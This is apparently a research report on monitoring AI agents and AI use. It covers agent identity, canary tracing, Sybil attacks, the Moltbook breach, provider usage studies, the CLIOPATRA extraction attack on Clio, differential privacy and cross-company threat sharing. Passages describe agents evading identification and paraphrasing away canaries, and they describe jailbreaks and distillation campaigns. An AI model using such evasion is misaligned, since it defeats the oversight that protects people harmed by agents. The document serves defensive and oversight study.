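A log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* protects the events that reach it but explicitly does not guarantee that every event will. If an agent sends an order through another channel, the log will have no entry for it. The other firm's log may reveal the gap, since the factory would have a record of an incoming order with no matching outgoing one. If neither firm recorded the exchange, the joined log would look complete. Legal duties to keep logs may make such gaps rarer, and *AUDITA* mentions an IETF draft that maps its audit records to the logging article of the EU's AI Act.

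### Agents that don't identify themselves

Signing web requests is voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its web address and set up another, or use an ordinary browser and pass for a person. Websites can respond by giving identified agents better service. In 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher usage limits than the human site. They thought websites might need to introduce these channels soon, because agents would have less reason to use them once they could use ordinary pages well.

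A victim may be able to trace an agent that carries no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a canary, a distinctive piece of text, in what the agent reads. The company that runs the agent then searches its records for the text and finds the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. Someone who is hiding could filter out strange phrases, so the researchers also built canaries that depend on meaning and survive paraphrasing. Removing those made the agents worse at their tasks. The victim still has to work out which company to ask, but there are so few large providers that the victim could ask all of them.

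This doesn't work for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no provider with records to search. Nobody routinely issues IDs to such agents either. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites. Let's Encrypt is a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's address, and it helped make encrypted connections almost universal. Agents have no widely trusted equivalent, and it is unclear who would pay for one. Such a service would help honest people who run their own agents and might otherwise be locked out of services. Fraudsters would not apply for IDs, so a bank or phone company would still have to decide what an agent without one may do.

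### One owner with many agents

IDs can also be too easy to get. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million agents but only roughly 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's report on the site's database at the end of January 2026, says that anyone could register agents in an automated loop with no limit, and that people could post while pretending to be agents. The number of people may be even smaller than 17,000, because the database counted accounts and one person could have opened several.

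In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers several identities and uses them to praise another of its identities. A buyer's agent that checks the reviews then sees a seller that appears to have many satisfied customers.

False identities also distort population-level signals. Suppose that 1,000 agents on a marketplace begin recommending the same product. A count of agents might suggest that the behaviour is spreading quickly. But if one owner controls 950 of them and the other 50 have separate owners, only 51 owners are involved, and most of the activity is one coordinated campaign. Monitors should count both agents and owners, because 950 agents can still do damage when they act together.

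One remedy is to tie every agent to a verified owner and allow each person only one basic credential. Websites already limit duplicate accounts by checking official documents, phone numbers or bank cards, which one person can't easily obtain in large numbers. A marketplace can also look for accounts that register together and behave alike. The concern is an owner who makes many agents look independent. Owning many agents is not itself suspicious, as a large retailer might need hundreds.

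### Stolen credentials

The Moltbook database also contained the access key of every agent. Until the site fixed the vulnerability, anyone who found it could post as any agent, and Wiz's researchers were able to edit existing posts. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Posts from that period are therefore poor evidence of what any particular agent did.

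Better logs don't remove this risk. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* says an agent can't later deny a logged action unless someone has stolen the organisation's signing key. In the paper cup example, a thief with the wholesaler's key could have ordered the 400 cartons, and every check would point to the wholesaler. In 2024 Chan and colleagues warned that people who trust IDs too much could accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They argued that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

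NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September 2026 to help organisations keep access tokens from attackers. Once an attacker has a credential, the owner needs to cancel it, which is difficult without a central provider that can reach everyone who might check it. Decentralised systems usually make credentials expire quickly instead. If a credential lasts an hour, an attacker who copies it has at most an hour to use it. But an agent that runs for 30 days on hourly credentials needs 720 renewals, and it might have to stop if the issuer has an outage.

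### What people lose when agents carry IDs

An agent's ID can reveal a lot about its user, even without naming them. Suppose someone's agent visits a clinic, a trade union and an employment lawyer in one afternoon and shows each site the same identifier. Anyone who combined the three sites' records could probably guess the person's situation, and might work out who they are. In 2024, Chan and colleagues compared this with the cookies that track people across websites. They also worried that services would rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away. In a 2025 paper, they added that losing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers.

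A victim can't seek compensation if an agent's identifier can't be traced to anyone. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper compares identity binding with car number plates, which tie a car to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

With pseudonymous credentials, an issuer could check a person's identity once, and the person's agent could then show each website a different pseudonym, along with proof that a real person is responsible for it. A website could ban a pseudonym but couldn't link it to the same person's pseudonyms on other sites. If the agent committed fraud, a court could order the issuer to reveal who is behind it. South and colleagues describe credentials that support part of this scheme by letting an agent disclose only the facts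 a website needs. The draft for signed web requests does not include anonymous authentication, so pseudonyms would need a separate standard.

The arrangement protects people from websites better than it protects them from the issuer. The issuer's register would be valuable to thieves, and an overreaching government could demand names from it. Requiring a court order offers less protection in countries where the courts do what the government wants. Splitting the register between organisations in two countries, so that neither could identify anyone alone, would reduce the danger but slow investigations. Separate pseudonyms also make it harder to notice an agent that misbehaves a little on many websites. To detect one, the websites would have to report the misbehaviour they see to the issuer, which would give the issuer still more information.

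People who never use agents may lose some anonymity too. To enforce a rule that agents must identify themselves, a website that can't tell agents from people would have to ask every visitor for proof. The proof could show only that the visitor is human, but people without the right documents or phone might be shut out.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that make large payments or contact people, and wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs. That seems about right. The three firms that traded paper cups had little anonymity to lose, since they had accounts with one another and their banks already knew who they were. An agent that only reads public web pages can do less harm, and its user may want to keep that reading private.

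## Getting usage data without exposing users

A monitor can use signed logs to explain a single event, such as the wrong order for paper cups. To find out how often such events happen, and to whom, it needs data on how people use AI systems. AI companies hold most of this data, much of which is private conversations about health, money and work.

### What to ask providers for

Stein and colleagues listed data for governments, and gave a reason for requesting each item and a drawback of doing so. The table summarises the main items.

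| Data | What it would show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | Which products are growing; how much use to set against reported incidents | Coarse, and a survey may do as well |
| Use by sector and region | Whether hospitals, say, rely heavily on one model | Competitors could spot gaps in the market |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Which uses regulators should examine first | The same commercial sensitivity |
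| Use of tools, such as a web browser | How far systems can act on their own | May reveal proprietary information |
| Chat logs, with users' consent | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who agree to share may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse; attackers may learn from the figures |
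| Incidents and other harms | Failures that could happen again | Cost, and disagreement about what counts |

A company can count users, requests and sectors from its account and billing records. But a person or a program has to read the conversations to find out what requests are for or how much misuse occurs, and this creates most of the privacy problem.

Misuse figures are also hard to interpret. A company that closes 10,000 accounts may have more abusers than one that closes 1,000, or it may just search for them more thoroughly. If regulators hold a high figure against a company, it has a reason to find less misuse. Companies should therefore report how they look for misuse along with what they find.

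### Ways to obtain the data

Governments can ask companies for usage data or require them to provide it. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Voluntary schemes are quick to set up, but the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data. A 2017 law also lets the ONS require businesses to complete surveys. Compulsory surveys cover every company, but officials need to know enough to ask the right questions.

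Surveys of the public cover every product at once. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Web traffic data also covers many products, and the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses it to compare countries and age groups. Neither method captures what people and chatbots write to each other.

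Surveys and chat logs can also give very different results. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a survey of US workers in which the top 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of generative AI use, compared with 57% in chat log data. The paper links this gap to how researchers match conversations to job tasks, so chat logs aren't necessarily more accurate than surveys.

Users can donate their conversations. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers analysed 3.4 million of them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used a smaller paid panel of 2,626 ChatGPT and Gemini users. Donors choose whether to take part and sometimes which conversations to share. That choice matters most for sensitive subjects. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations with AI companions,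 and 145 were left after the researchers removed very short exchanges and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

### What companies have published

Companies' own studies are much larger than most donated datasets. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) covered the consumer product. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of all messages over the period studied. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) gives newer figures, with practical advice now the largest category at 28.1% and coding help at only 4.6%. A companion article, Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026), puts decisions at 21.6% of work requests in the United States.

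One company's users aren't representative of everyone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic published usage studies on the same day in 2025. Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT dominates personal uses* that ChatGPT's consumer versions served mainly personal purposes, while Claude had the edge in business. The studies also used different data and methods. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes ATLAS, a study of Google's own products that the company published in July 2026.

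In spring 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies of Claude conversations, and its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports the early results. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. An Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary analysis suggests that newer models save programmers more time.

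| Study | Conversations | Main subject | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Over 1 million | Topics; work and personal use | Minors; business products |
| Google's ATLAS, July 2026 | 15 million | Tasks, across more than 150 countries | Other companies' products |
| Anthropic's pilot, August 2026 | About 250,000 in each of three studies | Delegation, feelings, time saved | Business plans and customers who reach Claude through the API |
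| Rutgers, October 2026 | 3.4 million | 28 subjects, by age and time of day | Other chatbots; people outside the US panel |

The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that minors were excluded, though they are among the people a monitor would most want to know about. The pilot's omission of business use also matters, because a company's CV screener or purchasing agent normally uses a model through the API.

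The categories make comparison difficult too. Health is the largest subject in the Rutgers data, at one conversation in ten, while practical advice is the largest in OpenAI's. Both findings could be true, because a question about back pain might be counted under either category. Companies would need to label a common set of test conversations before anyone could compare their percentages.

These studies show much more about what people ask for than about what happens afterwards. A log may show that someone asked about stopping a medicine, but not whether they stopped. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. This could connect use with its effects, at least among people willing to be interviewed.

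The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI developers on their disclosures, shows that the gap is widespread. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The subjects companies disclosed least about included use and impact after release, training data, and computing power. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that companies were less open about what happened after release than about how they built their models.

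### What EU law gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data that companies have not published. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to the national authority that supervises the company. Their research must concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or children, or the company's measures against those risks. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A company that does not have the data, or believes that access would endanger security or trade secrets, can ask the authority to amend the request.

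Article 40 also gives researchers access to a service's publicly visible data, with fewer conditions. This helps those who study public posts, but it is of little use for studying chatbots because conversations are private.

Until 2026 no chatbot was on the list. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, calling it a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May writes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

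It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users. They expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions over the coming months. One is whether a researcher could study a long conversation about suicidal thoughts in which ChatGPT never searched the web. If such conversations are excluded, researchers could not use Article 40 to study some of those that matter most for public health.

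### How Clio summarises conversations

A company that wants to publish patterns without publishing conversations can have a language model do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Suppose a user asks Claude how to get a deposit back from a named landlord in a small town. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

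1. **Extract features.** Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as "What task is the user working on?", and leaves out private details. Here the answer might be "recover a rental deposit".
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
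4. **Summarise.** Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Check.** Claude scores each description for identifying details, and Clio removes those that fail.

An analyst would see only a group's name, such as "Help with rental disputes", and its size. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

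The results depend heavily on the question. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. Anthropic suspected that the wording of one of the Oxford group's questions had produced misleading groups, so it withheld the results. The outside researchers could not have found the problem by reading the conversations, because they never had access to them.

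Anthropic's safety staff use a less restricted version. It keeps small groups, skips the final check, and lets a few authorised people trace results to accounts. They used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Outsiders who receive only the filtered results may therefore miss patterns that the company can investigate.

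### Can someone get private details out of Clio?

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and its answers were almost always right. Clio's final check failed to catch major leaks. With 100,000 conversations in the data, the attack remained accurate but worked on fewer targets.

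Anthropic commissioned a team at Imperial College London to audit the data from its pilot. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with the offer of more, and could not identify any user, though it linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance and most planted conversations would not be in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the design beforehand, and that the audit did not consider this.

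The two results are compatible because the audit tested data that nobody is known to have attacked, while *CLIOPATRA* tested what an attacker could achieve under favourable conditions. Sampling helps protect users. If a study takes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample must plant about 50,000, and the target's own conversation will probably not be in the sample. But that protection disappears if a company analyses every conversation, as it might have to in order to find a rare harm.

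### Differential privacy

Dropping small groups from published results can fail to hide them, even without an attack. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a study of 100 conversations reports low frustration in 70% and medium frustration in 29%. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was in the hidden "high" category.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. Let M be an analysis that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The analysis is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

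Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The guarantee is that one person's data can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee is very weak.

A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accuracy. If a company publishes a count to which each person can add at most one, it can meet the definition by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. That is about 1.4 for an ε of 1, 14 for 0.1 and 141 for 0.01. The privacy losses from separate questions add up, so 100 questions at an ε of 0.1 give a total ε of 10. A company therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the precision of each answer.

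The guarantee holds no matter what an attacker already knows, even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the data. Clio has no such guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that its rich written descriptions make formal guarantees difficult, so they use several imperfect layers of protection and test the results.

*Urania* (2025) takes a similar approach but adds a formal privacy guarantee. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it chooses keywords for each group. A language model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone. The descriptions are less detailed as a result, because the noise makes a word that appears in only a few conversations unlikely to be chosen as a keyword.

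### Finding a harm that is one in a million

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer about combining two medicines in one of every million conversations, a provider with 100 million conversations has 100 cases. If the provider drops groups smaller than 500 from its published results, those cases will not appear. Ten providers of the same size would have 1,000 cases together, twice the minimum, but if each applies the rule before sharing its results, the combined figure is still zero. For the cases to appear, the providers would have to pool them first and apply the rule to the total.

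The figure of 500 is invented, and real minimums have been lower. OpenAI's 2025 study used a minimum of 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College audit, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare harms.

For a harm that is already defined, adding noise to the count works better than setting a minimum. Each provider could publish its count with an ε of 0.1, so a true count of 100 would typically appear as something between 86 and 114. Ten such counts would add up to about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and no provider would have to release a conversation. A person who used all ten services might appear in all ten counts, which would raise their total ε to 1, but that still provides meaningful protection.

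Adding noise helps less with a harm that nobody has anticipated. Clio can discover unexpected patterns, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare ones. The 100 dangerous answers might not form their own group and could instead end up in a large one called "Questions about medicines".

Small samples would also probably miss a harm this rare. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, would contain 0.25 cases on average and have a 78% chance of containing none.

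The hardest part may be recognising the cases. A classifier that wrongly flags only one conversation in 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms in 100 million conversations, along with at most 100 real cases. Pooling data from ten providers would not improve that ratio. Reviewers would have to read the flagged conversations, so to count 100 harmful answers accurately, a provider might have to show them about 1,000 harmless private conversations. That loss of privacy seems acceptable for a danger to life, but harder to justify for something like bad travel advice.

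### Use that nobody logs

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic leaves these customers out of Clio studies. It also excludes certain accounts from its safety analysis, including trusted organisations with such contracts. Organisations that handle sensitive data have the most reason to want these terms, so both may miss important uses in medicine, law and finance.

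A provider could still count some things without keeping the text. While the provider processes a request, a classifier could label its purpose and add one to the running total for that purpose. The provider would then delete the request as agreed. Customers would have to accept the labeling and counting in their contracts. Nobody could check the labels later, because the text would be gone.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and links them to many cases of misuse. When a company runs such a model on rented servers, the cloud host can at least report how much computing power it uses. Stein and colleagues expect large-scale data collection to be difficult when people run the models on their own machines. Surveys and donated conversations can cover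 some of this use, but hardly any of the criminal use.

Stricter safeguards can lower the abuse figures from large providers without reducing abuse overall. If the safeguards drive 300 of 1,000 abusers to models on their own computers, the providers' total falls to 700 although nobody has stopped. A monitor should look for a matching rise elsewhere, such as in police reports, before treating the fall as an improvement.

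### What outside verification would require

Critics of company studies say that companies publish only what they want others to see. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel and colleagues built the AI Observatory, which contains 24,521 donated conversations with 52 models from several companies. It is independent but far too small to check most company figures, and its data end in 2025.

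Anthropic's pilot addresses part of the objection. The researchers chose their own questions and could publish unfavourable findings, and Anthropic released the data they received. But Anthropic chose research groups it already knew, drew the samples and ran the tool. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. None of this suggests that Anthropic hid anything important, but an outsider could not have ruled that out.

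To verify such a study, an auditor would first need to know that the sample came from all the relevant conversations. The auditor could draw the sample and compare the company's total number of conversations with a separate record, such as its bills for computing power.

The auditor also needs to check the labels. If they read 1,000 random conversations, the share they find in any category will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure, which is close enough to check a claim that 28% of requests are for practical advice. The auditor could avoid reading the conversations of people who have not consented by running the company's classifier on donated conversations, such as those from the Rutgers panel, and comparing its labels with those of human readers.

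Neither check works for rare harms, because 1,000 random conversations would almost certainly contain no examples of them. The auditor could instead plant test conversations through ordinary accounts, as an attacker would. If the auditor plants 200 and the company's classifier finds 150, the classifier probably misses about a quarter of similar cases. The company would have to agree to this in advance and remove the test conversations from its published figures.

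Somebody also has to hold the data during an audit. In OpenAI's 2025 study, an outside company held the data used to analyze users' jobs and demographics, and researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. A regulator could appoint such a company and choose the queries. The regulator should not need to hold the conversations itself, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. Auditing every large provider could be expensive because it would require many studies, and Anthropic found even three slow and costly to run, largely because of the privacy reviews.

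## Sharing warning signs between companies

Usage studies usually appear months after the conversations they describe, which is too late to stop misuse in progress. To stop it sooner, companies have to tell one another what they are seeing as it happens.

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed signs that Chinese AI companies were distilling its models, or training other models on their answers, on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Chinese companies gained access by deception and then released their new models with open weights, which allows people to use them without the monitoring applied to the originals. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that such attacks had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said the information needed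 to counter them is "distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors".

The three disclosures don't establish whether one group was behind all the attacks, and the companies could find out only by comparing records. Someone can also divide a harmful project among several providers so that each sees only harmless parts.

### How pooling improves detection

In a hypothetical example, five AI providers each look for the same narrow type of suspicious request. Each flags an average of 4 a day and raises an alert on any day with 11 or more. If the requests are unrelated, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events, and each provider reaches 11 by chance on about 0.3% of days. At least one of the five raises a chance alert on about 1.4% of days, or about once every ten weeks.

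A campaign then adds 3 requests a day at each of the five providers, raising the average at each to 7. On a given day, each provider has only about a 10% chance of reaching the 11 requests that trigger an alert, and the chance that at least one of the five raises an alert is about 40%.

If the providers add up their counts, they normally expect 20 a day and can set the alert level at 34. Chance alone produces a total that high about once a year. The campaign raises the expected total to 35, so they have about a 59% chance of detecting it on any one day. If they instead lower the alert level to 31 and accept nearly as many false alarms as before pooling, that chance rises to 77%.

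| Arrangement | Alert level | False alarms (share of days) | Chance of detection in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 11 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Five providers, separately | 11 each | 1.4% | 40% |
| Five providers, pooled | 34 | 0.3% | 59% |
| Five providers, pooled, lower alert level | 31 | 1.3% | 77% |

As with the delivery disputes at the 300 shops, the extra cases add up in full while random ups and downs partly cancel out. If each of n providers has b ordinary requests a day and the campaign adds s, the total rises by ns, but its normal variation is only √(nb):

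Signal-to-noise ratio = ns ÷ √(nb) = √n × (s ÷ √b)

The ratio therefore grows with the square root of the number of providers. It is 3 ÷ √4, or 1.5, for one provider and about 3.4 for five. Doubling the five-provider ratio would take 20 providers.

Providers should keep their own alerts running alongside the pool. If the campaign sent all 15 extra requests to one provider, that provider would receive 19 on average and raise an alert about 98% of the time, while the pool would still have a 59% chance of raising one. Pooling also saves little time against a campaign that lasts for weeks. The five separate monitors would catch it after two and a half days on average, and the pool (at the higher alert level) after a little under two.

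The calculation's most important assumption is that the providers can match events across companies. Suppose each provider flags 400 requests a day in total, spread across 100 types, and the companies have no common labels for the types. They can then only add up all their flagged requests. That total is 2,000 a day and normally varies by about 45, so nobody would notice 15 more.

It also assumes that ordinary requests rise and fall independently. But a news story can prompt curious people to ask every chatbot the same thing on the same day. If the daily counts of every pair of providers had a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the total would double and the signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 3.4 to 2.4. Finally, the campaign has to reach most of the providers. If it adds 3 requests at one provider and none elsewhere, adding the other four providers' counts lowers the ratio from 1.5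 to 0.7.

### What to share and how

Daily counts are enough for this calculation, but a company can't close an account based on a count alone. Companies can share more specific information, though doing so has greater drawbacks.

| What a company shares | What the recipient can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Account identifiers, such as email addresses | Look for the same person among its own users | Personal data; a mistake follows the person |
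| Behavioural patterns, such as unusual timing | Find related accounts under other names | Innocent users may behave alike; a leak would help offenders |
| Vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) | Test and fix its own models | Dangerous if it leaks before everyone has a fix |
| Aggregate counts | Notice a rise across the industry | Useless without common definitions; identifies nobody |

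Companies could share warning signs in two stages, exchanging counts every day and identifiers only when the pooled count raises an alert. Most users' details would then never leave the company that holds them.

The simplest way to share is for one company to contact another, as OpenAI did when it warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials. This is quick if the sender knows whom to call. Direct contact becomes unwieldy as the group grows, because five companies form 10 pairs and 31 companies form 465. With a central hub, each company reports once and the hub can calculate the totals. But the hub is an attractive target for thieves, and every member has to trust whoever runs it.

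Private matching lets two companies find the accounts that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Hashing the lists is not enough, because a rival could guess email addresses just as it could guess quantities in the paper cup example. Instead, each company encrypts its own list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which encrypts it again with its own key. They use a form of encryption in which the order of the keys makes no difference:

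E_b(E_a(x)) = E_a(E_b(x))

Here x is an identifier, and E_a and E_b denote encryption with the first and second companies' keys. An account on both lists produces the same doubly encrypted value, while the other values look random. Two companies with 10,000 and 8,000 flagged accounts could learn that 12 accounts are on both lists while learning little else.

The method finds only exact matches, so a user can evade it with a new email address. A dishonest participant could also add a rival's customers to its own list to learn which ones the rival suspects. A match does not show that either company had good reason to suspect the person.

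### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information that it covers:

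- vulnerabilities in models, including jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a particular risk, and that with a vague one, either people receive too many irrelevant warnings or nobody is responsible for passing on the important ones.

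The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum says these exchanges led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of warnings, the share of members that contributed, or an example of a campaign that sharing helped to stop, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

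The agreement also leaves gaps. A fraud ring that pays for its accounts and uses a model to write polite business letters has not broken into a model or revealed a dangerous capability, so it might not fit any of the categories. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any start-ups, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Hugging Face, also not a member, could not have used this channel in July to ask whose agents had broken in. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that the members had not discussed how to counter distillation, even though it harms them, because of antitrust concerns.

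### Plans for an AI sharing centre

Many industries exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects reports of attacks and passes them on. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. In February 2026, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was still describing an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

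*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues against starting from scratch. An existing centre already has members and procedures, though its members may know more about network attacks than about misuse of chatbots. Confusingly, another body, apparently separate from the government's plan, took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025 (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025).

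The government moved faster on software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a presidential order in June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to find and fix these flaws with AI, and model developers can join voluntarily. In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, share the flaws that AI models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models. Its announced purpose is to fix vulnerable software, which is different from comparing suspicious accounts across AI providers.

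*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a hub where government and AI companies would pool information. Intelligence agencies have classified information about hostile groups, while companies have records of what people ask their models. Hersman is especially worried about biological weapons, because real cases are rare and there is no channel for sharing information about them. Their rarity also strengthens the argument for pooling, since a company that sees one worrying case a year has nothing to compare it with.

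### Lantern's published results

The most detailed figures on sharing between technology companies come from child protection. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could exchange signals about online child sexual abuse. A signal can be a web address, a hash of an image, a keyword or account details.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta shared signals from an investigation into a suspected abuser. The payments company Block then found 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service, and Microsoft found several on Xbox. Without Meta's information, Block would have had difficulty linking the payments to abuse. The police later made several arrests.

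| | 2025 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 983,602 | 2,047,982 |
| Accounts acted against | about 31,500 | 164,575 |
| Web addresses acted against | 27,646 | 163,112 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 17,778 | 26,119 |

The enforcement figures exclude any action taken by the company that sent the signal. They are also minimums, because reporting is voluntary and only 26 companies reported results for 2025. However, some of the accounts might have been found later without Lantern, and the figures can't show how many.

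Nearly half of Lantern's signals date from 2025, but only about a fifth of the account enforcement does. The Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies track their results. It also acknowledges that some signals are out of date when they arrive, and that companies are sharing fewer account details. These made up less than 1% of the signals in 2025. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of success. An AI hub would do better to publish how many signals led a recipient to something it had not already found, and how many turned out to be wrong.

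Lantern probably had an easier task than an AI hub would. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and a hash can identify a known image exactly. A request for help with chemistry or network security may come from a criminal, a student or a professional, and companies may disagree about which requests to flag. Lantern also has little experience with AI providers so far. Its signals about AI-generated material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but all of them were web addresses shared by social media companies, mostly for services that create fake nude images.

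### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by examining their actual effects on competition. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices. The legal risk grows if companies also exchange commercial plans, agree to delay products, or jointly refuse to serve a customer.

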